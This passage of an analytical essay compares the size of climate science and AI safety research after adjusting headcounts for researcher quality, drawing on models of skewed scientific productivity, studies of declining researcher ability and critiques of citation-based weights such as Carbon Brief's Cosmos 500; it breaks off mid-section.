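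Daniel and Todd write that the top 10% of workers in ordinary jobs produce 27–31% of the output, which would make Q look more equal than the work of mail carriers. This must be a mistake, because by their own percentiles even the best worker in 10,000 produces only 1.7 to 2.2 times the median, which implies a share of 13–16% for the top 10%. The figure of about a quarter given earlier for ordinary jobs is also too high and appears to come from the same calculation. The σ for these jobs is roughly 0.2 to 0.3, not 0.6.

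Other work makes the split between person and luck less certain. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the Q-model to 28 kinds of career in science, film, music and books. Luck accounted for 52% of the variance in a single work's log impact in theoretical computer science and 56% in space science and astronomy, far below the 82% for the physicists. The study used a different database, and a broad discipline mixes subfields with different citation habits, which the model may count as personal differences. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) challenges the assumption that Q stays constant. Scientists have short periods of unusually high impact that can begin at any point in a career, so even a perfect estimate of someone's average would not predict them.

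The sample also leaves out people who quit physics after a few papers, and covers only about 1% of the authors in the original database. Anyone hiring beginners, though, is choosing among people who may leave. Nobody knows what Q consists of. Sinatra and colleagues interpret it as an ability to make the most of a project, but say that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a scientist's education, institution or field. Janosov and colleagues suggest access to resources and early career steps as possible sources.

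### Can copying explain the same pattern?

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, argued that the pattern can be explained without talent. Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury had earlier traced identical misprints through reference lists and estimated that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. If scientists pick a few papers at random and copy some of the references, papers that already have many citations get more. This process, called cumulative advantage, can give one paper a thousand times as many citations as another of the same quality.

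Simple copying cannot explain why some scientists have many highly cited papers, so Simkin added reputation. In the new simulation, 1,000 identical scientists each publish 25 papers at the same moment, and the first round of citations is random. In each later round, which represents six months, scientists mostly copy citations from the previous round. The chance that they copy a given citation is proportional to the logarithm of the cited scientist's total citations so far. One citation in ten goes to the citing scientist's own work instead.

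After 20 rounds, or ten years, Simkin looked at the 25 most-cited papers out of 25,000. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had written three or more of them. If each paper's impact were independent of the others, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. The simulated careers also had roughly the same distributions of Q and p as the physicists' careers, although no simulated scientist was better than another.

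Simkin also found that Sinatra and colleagues had miscalculated one of the curves for their pure-luck model in the original paper, which made that model look worse than it was. With the correct curve, the Q-model still fits better, but by much less.

The simulation shows that a stable-looking Q is not proof of ability, but ability may still matter, and Simkin doesn't claim that citing is completely random. Of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, 27% were among the most-cited 0.93% of mathematicians, far more than chance would produce. The simulation also leaves out the order of a career, because all the papers come out at once. If reputation were the main cause, a scientist's later papers would probably do better than their early ones, but Sinatra and colleagues found no such trend after allowing for the number of papers.

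Under both explanations, a funder can predict an established researcher's future citations from past ones. For beginners, a good selection process might detect differences that already exist if Q reflects ability, but if Q reflects reputation, those differences have not yet formed.

### Daniel and Todd's conclusions

Daniel and Todd treat the Q-model as direct evidence that predictable output is heavy-tailed in science. They also cite scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as a predictor available before a career begins. Among participants, each extra point out of 42 was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations later. Over ten points, that compounds to about 29% more publications and 55% more citations. These differences are useful but small compared with those in mathematicians' eventual records.

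For most work the evidence is weaker. General mental ability predicts performance in ordinary jobs, but two large reviews of broadly the same data put the correlation at 0.51 and 0.22, depending on how they corrected for measurement problems. Squaring these correlations implies that ability explains 26% or 5% of the variance in performance. Daniel and Todd found little research on whether abilities multiply or add in complex jobs. Such research would help to settle how heavy the tail of predictable output is.

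The investigation left them "a little less confident" that very heavy-tailed predictable performance is widespread, and they thought common arguments for it were often too quick. They still thought it was probably common in complex work, where results can vary enormously. They reasoned that if output is the product of many factors and we can measure a good number of them, the product of those measurable factors will have a heavy tail too. But they said this guess relied more on general impressions than on the studies they had reviewed. They also advised against acting as if a heavy tail were certain. Someone who gives it a 50% chance should expect the top 1% to matter more than a bell curve implies, but less than if the heavy tail were certain.

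### What professors believe about their own productivity

Researchers may know things about their own prospects that citation counts don't show. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) tried to infer these beliefs from how much salary professors would give up for more research funding or time. In the simplest version of their method, a professor expects one more unit of some input, such as funding, to yield α units of knowledge and values each unit of knowledge at v dollars, so the professor should be willing to pay v · α for the input. If v is the same for everyone, differences in what professors would pay can be used to compare their α without measuring the knowledge itself.

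Real professors differ in more than α, so Bertolotti and colleagues used a fuller model. A researcher's output is

output = α · funding^γ · time^(1−γ)

where γ measures how much the work depends on money as opposed to time, and α, their productivity, is how much the researcher produces from given amounts of both. Professors in the model value salary, output and free time, and divide their hours between research, raising funds and other duties. The model also lets their preferences vary with their position, background and type of research.

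The data came from a survey of professors at the 158 US institutions that spend the most on research. The survey team emailed 131,672 people and 4,388 completed it, of whom Bertolotti and colleagues kept 4,003. The survey asked them to imagine that their university had offered each of four changes over the next five years:

- $250,000 more in guaranteed research funding
- $1 million more in guaranteed research funding
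- no more administrative duties
- 20 more hours of duties a month

Professors stated the lowest salary at which they would accept each offer. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

Bertolotti and colleagues estimated from these answers that, within broad fields such as the natural sciences, a professor at the 90th percentile of productivity expects to produce about 52 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. The ratio fell to about 29 when they compared people in narrower fields and adjusted for other differences. Among manufacturing firms, the ratio is usually between 1.5 and 5.

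For a lognormal distribution, the 90th-to-10th percentile ratio is exp(2 · 1.28 · σ), so a ratio of 29 corresponds to a σ of about 1.3 and a ratio of 52 to about 1.5. Both ratios describe expected productivity, before luck adds any variation. Taken at face value, they imply that professors foresee differences in productivity as large as the differences in past output in the worked example above.

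Bertolotti and colleagues call their results "plausible upper bounds", and there are good reasons not to take them at face value. The offers were hypothetical, so nobody lost salary by exaggerating. The method overstates the productivity of overconfident professors and understates that of modest ones. Preferences that the model misses can also appear as differences in productivity. Only 3.3% of those contacted completed the survey, although their publication and grant records closely resembled those of the people who didn't.

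The checks by Bertolotti and colleagues were moderately encouraging. Professors with higher estimated productivity had published more and been cited more. Answers to an unrelated question, about how much professors would pay for fast internet at home, were only weakly connected with their answers about research.

Productivity accounted for 46% of the variance in log output. The remaining 54% comes from differences in funding, research time and γ. None of it reflects luck, because output in the model is what professors expect to produce. The 46% also depends on how one treats the tendency of productivity and inputs to vary together, and leaving that out raises the figure to 80%.

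Bertolotti and colleagues couldn't tell how much of α is a researcher's own capability and how much is accumulated advantage, but they found a modest Matthew effect in resources. Professors whose grant and publication records were one standard deviation better had about 5–10% more funding and research time than their estimated productivity justified.

In the study's model, a planner who knew everyone's productivity could raise total output by 130–160% by redistributing existing funding and duties. Real funders lack this knowledge and probably can't easily get it from a CV, because professors' rank, background and type of research explained little of who had too much or too little support. Researchers may therefore be able to foresee much more about themselves than an employer can.

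The study also found that average productivity was similar in all five broad fields, from engineering and mathematics to the humanities. Differences in funding, and in how well each field distributed it, mattered more than differences in productivity. Bertolotti and colleagues regard this comparison as speculative because it assumes that knowledge in different fields can be measured on the same scale. Still, it does not support treating the average researcher in one field as much more productive than the average researcher in another.

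### If half of the variance is predictable

Suppose that log output is the sum of a part that we can foresee and an independent part that we can't, both following bell curves. Let r be the predictable share of the variance. Averaging over the unpredictable part multiplies everyone's expected output by the same constant, as with L above, so predicted output is lognormal with

σ for predictable output = σ · √r

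With σ = 1.3 and r = 0.5, this is 1.3 · 0.707, or about 0.92. The top-share formula from the previous section then gives Φ(0.92 − 1.28), or about 36%. The 10% of researchers we would have picked in advance therefore produce about 36% of the output, or 3.6 times the average per person. With perfect foresight, we would pick the 10% who turn out to be most productive, who produce 51% of the output, or 5.1 times the average.

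| Predictable share of variance | σ for predictable output | Foreseeable top 10% | Foreseeable top 1% | Median ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.30 | 51% | 15% | 43% |
| 75% | 1.13 | 44% | 11% | 53% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 36% | 8% | 66% |
| 25% | 0.65 | 26% | 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 0.41 | 19% | 3% | 92% |
| 0% (lottery) | 0 | 10% | 1% | 100% |

A share of one half is an assumption, but it is close to the 55% that the Q-model implies for physicists with long careers and a known Q. Few newcomers to climate science or AI safety have twenty papers and ten years of citations. If an employer can foresee only as much of the variance among them as tests of mental ability predict in ordinary jobs, between 5% and 26%, the 10% with the highest expected output would produce roughly 16–27% of the total. The typical newcomer's expected output would then be at least 80% of the average.

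## Quality-adjusted headcounts and when they change a comparison

With even a rough estimate of what each researcher is likely to produce, we can correct a field's headcount. We choose one reference researcher, for example the median researcher across all of science, and give everyone a weight equal to their expected output divided by that person's. The quality-adjusted headcount, Q, is the sum of the weights:

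Q = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N = N · w̄

Here N is the raw headcount and w̄ is the mean weight. For example, a group might have four full-time people: a leading scientist with a weight of 5, two colleagues with a weight of 1 each, and a first-year student with a weight of 0.4. The raw headcount is 4, the quality-adjusted headcount is 7.4, and the mean weight is 1.85. Someone who works half-time adds half their weight.

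The weights could come from papers, citations or colleagues' judgements, but the reference researcher has to be the same in both fields. If we compared climate scientists with the average climate scientist and AI safety researchers with the average AI safety researcher, the mean weight in each field would be 1, and the adjusted headcounts would equal the raw ones.

### Inequality that both fields share cancels out

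Dividing one field's quality-adjusted headcount by the other's gives

Q_climate / Q_safety = (N_climate / N_safety) · (w̄_climate / w̄_safety)

The ratio of quality-adjusted headcounts is the ratio of raw headcounts times the ratio of average quality. Inequality within a field affects the result only by changing that field's average. If typical researchers are equally good in both fields and output is equally unequal, average quality is the same in both, and adjusting for it doesn't change the comparison.

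If σ = 1.3 in both fields and the median researcher is the reference, the mean weight is exp(σ²/2), or about 2.33. The 600 AI safety researchers from before have a quality-adjusted headcount of about 1,400, and the 60,000 climate researchers have one of about 139,700. Both headcounts more than double, but the one for climate science is still 100 times as large.

Large and small fields both contain many people who contribute very little, in the same proportion. Counting only the most productive 10% gives 60 people in the small field and 6,000 in the large one, and counting only the top 1% gives 6 and 600.

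Small differences in inequality don't change the comparison much either. On a lognormal curve, the top 10% shares that Kwiek and Roszka found in Poland correspond to σ values of 1.16 for computer science, 1.12 for environmental science and 1.06 for Earth and planetary science. If the median researcher is equally productive in all three disciplines, the mean weights are 1.95, 1.87 and 1.76. Using the computer science weight for AI safety lowers the ratio from 100 to 96 if climate science gets the environmental science weight, or to 90 if it gets the Earth and planetary science weight.

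If σ is 1.3 in climate science, AI safety would need a σ of about 3.3 to close the gap this way. The top 1% of its researchers would then produce 84% of its output, compared with about 11% in Poland.

Average quality could also differ for reasons unrelated to inequality. If the average AI safety researcher did twice as much useful work as the average climate researcher, the ratio would fall to 50. If the AI safety average were half as high because the field had more beginners, the ratio would rise to 200. Checking such claims would require a common unit for comparing work as different as a climate projection and a method of testing language models, and nobody has a good one. The survey of American professors by Bertolotti and colleagues found similar average productivity across broad fields, which gives no reason to expect a difference anywhere near a hundredfold.

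Quality adjustment is more useful when two counts define the boundary of a field differently. Suppose that AI safety has 1,200 researchers, but a list of organisations includes only the more productive half, while the climate count includes everyone. The raw ratio of climate to AI safety researchers is then 100, but the true ratio is 50. With σ = 1.3, the missing half produces only about 10% of the field's output, so the 600 people on the list have a mean weight 1.8 times the field's average. Adjusting for this gives a ratio of 55, close to the true one. People at the edge of a field are the hardest to count, but they add little to a sum of weights.

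All of this assumes that contributions add up. If a field's success depended entirely on its best researcher, size would matter much less. With σ = 1.3, the best of 60,000 people would typically produce only about five times as much as the best of 600. Judging a field by its best researcher might make sense if it needs one decisive idea, but not in climate science, where thousands of local measurements and regional studies are each useful.

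### If the smaller field has better people

A field that needs only 600 people can be more selective than one that needs 60,000. Suppose that AI safety took all its members from the top 1% of researchers, while climate science took a representative sample. The mean weight of a top group is its share of all output divided by its share of the people:

mean weight of the top fraction p = Φ(σ − z) / p

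This weight is relative to the average researcher, and z is again the cutoff on a standard bell curve. With σ = 1.3, the top 1% produce 15% of the output, so their mean weight is about 15. If the 600 AI safety researchers were all in the top 1%, they would do the work of about 9,100 average researchers, and the ratio between the fields would fall from 100 to 6.6.

If AI safety drew only from the top 0.1%, the mean weight would be about 37, and climate science would still be larger by a ratio of 2.7. For the two fields to be equal, every AI safety researcher would have to be in the top 1 in 23,000. Finding 600 such people would take a pool of about 14 million researchers, and all 600 would have to choose AI safety.

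These figures assume that recruiters can predict everyone's output perfectly. If they can predict half of the variance, as in the last example of the previous section, the σ for predictable output is 0.92. The mean weight is then 8 for the top 1% and 15 for the top 0.1%, so the ratios are about 12.5 and 6.7. These numbers are more relevant because a weight represents expected output.

With a much larger σ, selection could close the gap, but only if it were very strict. The top 1% can't produce more than all of the output, so their mean weight can't exceed 100, however unequal researchers are. The top 0.1% would reach a mean weight of 100 at a σ of about 1.8, but the top 1% would then produce 30% of all output, well above what the studies of working researchers found.

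There is no sign that AI safety is this selective, since even McAleese's count of 600 includes first-year researchers. Climate science also has exceptional people, and any selection there would offset selection in AI safety.

Stronger recruits would also weaken the neglectedness argument. If the value of a field's work grows with the logarithm of its quality-adjusted headcount Q instead of its headcount N, a newcomer with weight w adds about k · w/Q. A field of excellent researchers is therefore less neglected than its headcount implies, and the hundredfold advantage of joining AI safety would shrink along with the ratio of the two fields' Q values.

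### Chance in small fields

A mean weight is an average over many possible fields, and a real field may be lucky or unlucky in its members. If N researchers are independent random draws from a lognormal distribution, the standard deviation of their total output, as a fraction of the expected total, is

√(exp(σ²) − 1) / √N

With σ = 1.3, the numerator is about 2.1. The total output of 60,000 people then varies by about 0.9%, that of 600 people by about 9%, and that of 30 people by about 38%. A 9% error hardly matters when comparing AI safety with climate science, since it would move the ratio from 100 to between about 92 and 109.

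The total output of a group of 30 depends heavily on whether it includes a top researcher. AI safety was about that size in 2017, by Todd's estimate, and many of its specialities and organisations are smaller today. A random group of 30 has about a 26% chance of including someone from the top 1%, who would on average produce about half as much as 30 average researchers combined. Most groups of 30 therefore produce less than the expected total, while a few produce far more. Two equally well-run groups can have very different records, and the reason won't be visible in either headcount.

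This variation comes partly from who joins and partly from luck afterwards. If half of the variance is foreseeable, differences in who joins make expected output vary by about 21% for a group of 30 people and about 5% for a group of 600. Good weights could correct for that part, but the rest becomes visible only once the work is done.

### Two models of how a field grows

The same reasoning applies to one field at two different times. If new members are drawn at random from the same pool as existing ones, the mean weight stays about the same and total output grows in proportion to headcount.

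McAleese reached this conclusion for AI safety by applying Lotka's law to posts on the Alignment Forum. Multiplying the number of authors with x posts, C/x^n, by x and adding up gives

total posts = C · (1 + 1/2^(n−1) + 1/3^(n−1) + …)

Doubling C doubles the number of authors at every level of productivity, so it doubles the total. McAleese set C to 80, the number of people who had posted at all. With n = 2.3, only about 56 of them would have exactly one post, but the total is proportional to C for any value of C.

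McAleese added that more posts don't necessarily mean faster progress. Extra people help most when a large problem can be divided among individuals or teams working separately. Even if quality matters more than quantity, a larger field should contain more talented people.

An earlier version of McAleese's calculation used Price's law and came to a gloomier conclusion, that productivity grows only linearly while the number of contributors grows exponentially. A reader pointed out that the square root of an exponential is still an exponential:

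√(e^(gt)) = e^(gt/2)

If a field grows by 21% a year, the square root of its size grows by 10% a year and doubles about every seven years. The argument is also flawed because Price's law describes how many people produce half of the output, not how much output there is. In the limiting case of Price's own model, P authors write about P · ln(P) papers, so output grows slightly faster than the number of authors. 60,000 authors would write about 170 times as many papers as 600 authors.

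The second model is less favourable to growth. It assumes that people join a field in order of ability, starting with the ablest. The table shows the results for a hypothetical pool of 60,000 potential researchers with σ = 1.3. Weights are relative to the average person in the pool.

| People who have joined | Share of the pool | Mean weight if all output is foreseeable | Mean weight if half of the variance is foreseeable |
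|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1% | 15.2 | 8.0 |
| 1,200 | 2% | 11.3 | 6.4 |
| 6,000 | 10% | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 30,000 | 50% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 60,000 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Going from 600 people to 1,200 raises total output by 48% if all output is foreseeable and by 61% if half of the variance is foreseeable. Going from 30,000 to 60,000 raises it by only 11% and 22%, respectively. The newest recruits add less than the average member, even before we allow for the best problems running out.

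Real fields probably lie between the two models. People choose a field partly because they would be good at it, but also because they care about the subject, know someone who works in it or happen to find a job there. In a new field with little money or prestige, members may stand out more for their interest in the problem than for their ability.

### Falling ability among American researchers

The most detailed evidence on how expansion affects average ability covers American research as a whole, not a single field. It belongs to a debate that the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb shaped with *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of ideas divided by the number of researchers. For the whole economy, they measured the growth of ideas by growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic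 growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain.

Growth in total factor productivity has been flat or falling for decades, while Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, so research productivity must have fallen enormously. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), an essay on an earlier version of the work, puts the fall at about 25-fold per researcher over ninety years and mentions similar results for transistors and soybeans. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity was declining in more than 85% of the firms they sampled, by around 10% a year on average. The decline across the whole economy implies that entirely new kinds of product don't make up for diminishing returns in the old ones, a possibility they also considered.

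The paper's title suggests one explanation, that the easier discoveries have already been made. Another is that the average researcher has become less able as research has expanded. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu tried to measure how much of the decline the second explains. The published version estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021.

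Ekerdt and Wu counted people as researchers if they worked in science, engineering or related occupations and said that research or development was their main activity at work. They used a national survey of college graduates to find the fraction of each occupation that met this definition. They then applied those fractions to census data going back to 1960, which gave them the number of researchers and the distribution of their pay.

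An earlier draft, Ekerdt and Wu (2024), attributes the growth in researchers to many more people going to college. Between 1960 and 2017, researchers rose from 0.6% of the workforce to 1.4%, and their number grew about sixfold. Graduates rose from 10.5% of the workforce to 37%, though the share of them who went into research fell from 5.6% to about 3.7%.

Nobody can observe ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from pay. They used a Roy model, in which people choose the kind of work that offers them the most. People differ in how much they gain from college and how good they would be at research and at other graduate jobs. They assumed that the distribution of these abilities in the population stayed the same, so average ability among researchers changed only because different people chose research.

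Two patterns in pay made it possible to estimate the model, the first being the spread of earnings. If a profession lowers a high entry threshold, the newcomers extend the range at the bottom. Earnings among researchers and among other graduates became much more unequal after 1960, which fits a lower threshold for going to college.

The second pattern comes from people who moved into or out of research. Ekerdt and Wu assumed that people who leave research were nearly indifferent between it and other work, and so resemble those an expansion draws in. About 20% of researchers left research between rounds of the survey from 2010 to 2015. After adjustment for gender, race and ethnicity, they had earned 5.2% less than those who stayed. Graduates who moved into research had earned 13.4% more than those who stayed in other work. People on the boundary between research and other work were therefore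 below average for researchers but above average for other graduates.

College expansion accounts for nearly all of the estimated fall in researchers' average ability. In the model, graduates' choice between research and other work slightly raised that average, because a smaller share of graduates now become researchers.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Ekerdt and Wu compared two long-running surveys of young Americans, one begun in 1979 and the other in 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower and more varied scores on an aptitude test, while other workers' scores showed no such change. The draft also cites Danish research showing that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially as the number of doctoral places grew after 2002.

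The evidence from patents is more ambiguous. Ekerdt and Wu compared patents granted in the same year and looked only at inventors' first ten years. They found that inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. Adjusting for the type of technology and the number of coauthors barely changed the gap. But Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the later inventors might have been less experienced, or might have needed longer to learn what their field already knew.

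The main weakness is the assumption that all of the growth in pay inequality came from changes in who went to college and into research. Pay also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less, so other factors may have contributed. Ekerdt and Wu chose not to subtract that increase, arguing that it mostly reflects conditions particular to those jobs and that subtracting it could greatly understate the fall in ability. According to their sensitivity figures, if a tenth of the increase in inequality among researchers and other graduates had another cause, the estimated fall would be about 47% instead of 53%. A larger share would reduce the estimate further. The results held when they looked only at researchers under 35, which makes it less likely that older researchers' income from past successes explains the pattern.

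### What this changes about Bloom and colleagues' result

Bloom and colleagues had already tried to allow for quality. They measured research effort as spending on research divided by the average wage of men with a college degree, hoping that higher pay would reflect higher ability. Ekerdt and Wu show why this fails if that wage moves with researchers' average pay. Let p be the price of one unit of research ability. Then

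spending = p · N · w̄

average wage = p · w̄

spending ÷ average wage = N

When average ability falls, the average wage falls too, so dividing by the average wage removes the change that the adjustment was meant to capture and gives a raw headcount.

To separate ability from the difficulty of finding ideas, Ekerdt and Wu used a standard growth model:

new ideas per year = A^φ · Q

Here A is the stock of existing ideas and Q is the number of researchers times their average ability. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier. If it is negative, they make new ones harder, as when people fish out a pond. When ideas grow at a steady rate,

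φ = 1 − (growth in number of researchers + growth in average ability) ÷ growth in ideas

The 2024 draft uses growth rates of about 2.6% a year for the number of researchers and 1.5% a year for total factor productivity. If average ability hadn't changed, φ would be about −0.72. The draft estimates that average ability fell 48.9% between 1960 and 2017, which raises φ to 0.07. The draft also gives the fall as 0.86% a year, but 48.9% over 57 years compounds to about 1.2% a year, the rate that produces 0.07. The published estimate of 52.6% over 61 years also comes to about 1.2% a year, so φ would change little if the other inputs stayed the same.

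On these figures, the fall in researchers' average ability accounts for between a third and a half of the decline in research productivity since 1960, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest may be because ideas are getting harder to find. The fall in average ability should stop once the share of the workforce doing research stops growing, whereas a low φ would hold back growth permanently. In the simplest version of the model, long-run growth in income per person equals population growth divided by 1 − φ. If the population grows by 1% a year, the higher value of φ raises long-run income growth per person from 0.58% to 1.08% a year.

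Others doubt that there is a decline to explain. Fort and coauthors, in work described by the American think tank EIG, used more than forty years of data on firms' research spending, patents and growth. They found that firms were getting at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before, and that firms' ability to turn ideas into growth was fairly stable. These findings don't directly contradict a fall in researchers' ability, because if less able researchers earn less, ideas per dollar can hold steady while ideas per researcher fall.

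Even if average ability among American researchers has halved, that alone would not change the comparison between climate science and AI safety. Both fields now recruit from the same expanded group of graduates, so the decline would lower both averages by the same proportion. It would matter if we compared today's AI safety researchers with the climate scientists of 1960.

We also can't infer from the estimate what happens when a single field expands, because Ekerdt and Wu studied the choice between research and other work, and someone who moves from machine learning to AI safety was already a researcher. If growth had halved the average quality of climate researchers but not of AI safety researchers, the quality-adjusted ratio of climate researchers to AI safety researchers would be 50 instead of 100.

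## What to weight researchers by

The weights used so far came from assumed distributions. To replace them with real ones, we need a measure of each person's contribution that works in both fields. The obvious candidates are papers, journal prestige, citations, pay, expert judgement and the share of a person's time spent on the problem. Several of these can rank people within one field fairly well, but using them to compare two fields is much harder.

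### Papers and journals

Papers are the easiest thing to count. Carbon Brief ranks climate research institutions by how often their experts appear in the author lists of the works in its database. But a minor update counts as much as a new theory, and *Quality versus quantity in scientific impact* (Kaur, Ferrara and colleagues, 2014) mentions researchers who improve their numbers by splitting one result into several papers. Comparing fields by papers also assumes that a typical paper takes the same amount of work in each. An ice-core study can require years of drilling and laboratory analysis, while some experiments on language models take a few weeks.

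The choice between papers and citations can greatly change a comparison. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI research by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. It credited each institution with a share of each paper equal to its share of the authors. Carnegie Mellon University had about 14 times as many papers as OpenAI (878 to 64), but both had slightly more than 17,000 citations.

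Journal prestige is a crude way to add quality to a paper count. Kwiek and Roszka used it for Polish scientists, but in climate science it would undervalue some of the most useful work. Of the 500 most cited publications in Carbon Brief's database, 54 appeared in *Science* and 36 in *Nature*, the two best-known general science journals, but none of the top ten appeared in either. The top ten include statistical methods and descriptions of datasets, which usually go to specialist journals however many people will use them. In AI safety, where researchers publish mostly at conferences or online, journal rank would give most work no weight.

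### Citations and the Cosmos 500

A citation at least suggests that another researcher found the work useful. In June 2026 Carbon Brief published the Cosmos 500, a ranking of the most cited authors in its climate database. An author's score is the number of citations from works in the database to anything the author wrote.

Philippe Ciais, a French specialist in the carbon cycle, comes first with a score of 69,655. This is unsurprising, as Ciais has co-written almost 1,300 studies and helped to set up a network of 180 measurement stations across Europe. Other rankings are odder. R Core Team, which maintains the free statistical programming language R, is 100th with 24,696. Its whole score comes from the R manual, which researchers cite when they use the language. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied how people make decisions, is 157th. Syukuro Manabe, a pioneer of climate modelling,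 is 281st, two places above Kahneman's collaborator Amos Tversky.

Fourteen people in Carbon Brief's top 500 have an h-index of 10 or less, on a list where values above 100 are common. One of them, Manuel Fuentes of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, ranks 67th, more than 200 places above Manabe. Some of these h-indexes may be too low, because OpenAlex, the open catalogue that supplied the data, sometimes splits one person's work between several profiles. All fourteen scored highly because they co-wrote one of two papers describing a reanalysis, a dataset that combines past weather observations with a forecasting model to fill the gaps between them.

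The first of these papers, on the American NCEP/NCAR reanalysis, has 19,049 citations in the database, and the second, on the European ERA-Interim reanalysis, has 14,226. Dennis Joseph's entire score comes from the first paper, and C. Delsol's from the second. Carbon Brief uses full credit, meaning every co-author receives every citation. The NCEP/NCAR paper has 22 authors, so the ranking counts its citations 22 times, for a total of about 419,000, six times Ciais's score. The person in 500th place has 13,243 citations, so co-writing either paper is enough by itself to get onto the list. Since the ERA-Interim paper has 36 authors, the two papers can fill 58 of the 500 places.

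These people arguably deserve a high rank, because shared datasets are among the most valuable things in climate science. A 2024 report for the European weather centre estimated that ERA5, the successor to ERA-Interim, brings benefits of more than €1 billion a year even at the lower end. Developers also use it to train AI weather models. Citations may understate its value, since the Carbon Brief database has fewer than half as many for ERA5 as for ERA-Interim.

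This is a good argument for weighting the projects heavily, but it doesn't justify crediting each co-author with the whole project's value. Author lists don't show who did what, and they leave out many contributors. The datasets also depend on generations of weather observers and on the people who recovered their records.

### Splitting credit among co-authors

The main alternative to full credit is fractional credit, which divides the credit for a paper among its authors. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) gives the example of a paper by five people, where each author gets a weight of 1 under full credit and 0.2 under fractional credit.

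If the Cosmos 500 split each paper's citations equally among its authors, each NCEP/NCAR author would get about 866 for that paper and each ERA-Interim author about 395. People with no other widely cited work would probably drop off the list. R Core Team, a software group that counts as one author, would keep all 24,696 of its citations and might well come first. To stay ahead of it, Ciais would need to keep more than 35% of his current citations, which is unlikely for someone who often publishes in large teams.

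Kahneman would rise too, because two papers he wrote with Tversky have a combined 5,685 citations in the database, and each author would get about 2,840 from those alone. Fractional credit corrects for team size, but it can't separate climate research from the outside tools and ideas that climate researchers use.

Between fields, full credit adds a bias of its own. Suppose that a field has produced two papers, one by a single author with 5 citations and one by five authors with 15. The average paper has 10 citations, so relative to that average the papers score 0.5 and 1.5. Averaging over the six authorships gives

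full credit: (1 · 0.5 + 5 · 1.5) ÷ 6 = 1.33

Fractional credit gives each of the five coauthors a fifth of their paper, so the total credit is 2 instead of 6:

fractional credit: (1 · 0.5 + 5 · 0.2 · 1.5) ÷ 2 = 1

In a field where everyone works alone, the average is 1 under both methods. Full credit therefore makes the field with larger teams look a third better for no good reason. Waltman and van Eck conclude that full credit favours fields with a lot of co-authorship when papers with more authors also attract more citations. They recommend fractional credit for comparing universities or countries that work on different mixes of subjects.

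Even the corrected scores can't be used to compare climate science with AI safety. The correction measures each paper against its own field, so every field's average is 1 and only the number of papers is left to compare. Raw citation counts don't solve this, because they depend on how fast a field is growing and how long its reference lists are.

Kaur and colleagues refined the same idea by comparing each researcher with 1,000 artificial copies, which had the same number of papers from the same years and disciplines. Each paper in a copy received the citations of a randomly chosen paper from that year and discipline. A researcher who beats nearly all the copies has done better than the number of papers alone would explain. Ronald Coase, a Nobel-winning economist with a relatively low h-index, scored very well on this test. The test measures how researchers stand among their peers, so it is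 a good weight within a field but has the same limitation between fields.

### Why citations fit AI safety worse

AI safety researchers publish much of their work as forum posts, preprints and reports on company websites, and some of their work never leaves the company. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex and had to collect them from the company's own site. Their data also seem to lack an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's citation total by almost three-quarters. Strauss and colleagues also mention reports that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons.

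Recent studies of the field's literature have mostly covered conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, in order to investigate whether AI safety research deals with racism. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched twelve conferences and found 9,634 authors who had written about safety but not ethics, of whom only 1,233 had two or more papers.

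Both studies left out preprints, but they defined the field differently. Roytburg and Miller included work on robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs), while Silva put much of that work in a separate category. A significant portion of the papers reviewed in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) concern safe reinforcement learning, which aims to let systems learn by trial and error without dangerous mistakes. Someone weighting AI safety researchers by citations would first have to choose among these definitions.

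AI safety is also too young a field for citation counts to have settled. Sinatra and colleagues counted the citations each physics paper received in its first ten years, but 59% of the safety papers that Silva found are from 2025. In climate science, the newest publication in Carbon Brief's top 500 is from 2020.

Many citations of safety papers probably have little to do with safety. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) selects four influential alignment papers, each with more than 1,000 citations. At least three are about training AI systems from human feedback, a method companies use to make chatbots more useful as well as less harmful. A citation from an engineer improving a product counts as much as one from a safety researcher.

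Useful negative results may get hardly any citations. If a team shows that a promising way of monitoring AI systems doesn't work, other teams can drop it, and most of them will never write a paper that would cite the finding. A high citation count also doesn't mean that anyone has checked the result. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), none of the alignment papers examined had independent verification.

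### Pay and expert judgement

Ekerdt and Wu inferred researchers' ability from their pay. Between two fields, their relation between pay and ability gives

pay ratio = (p_safety / p_climate) · (w̄_safety / w̄_climate)

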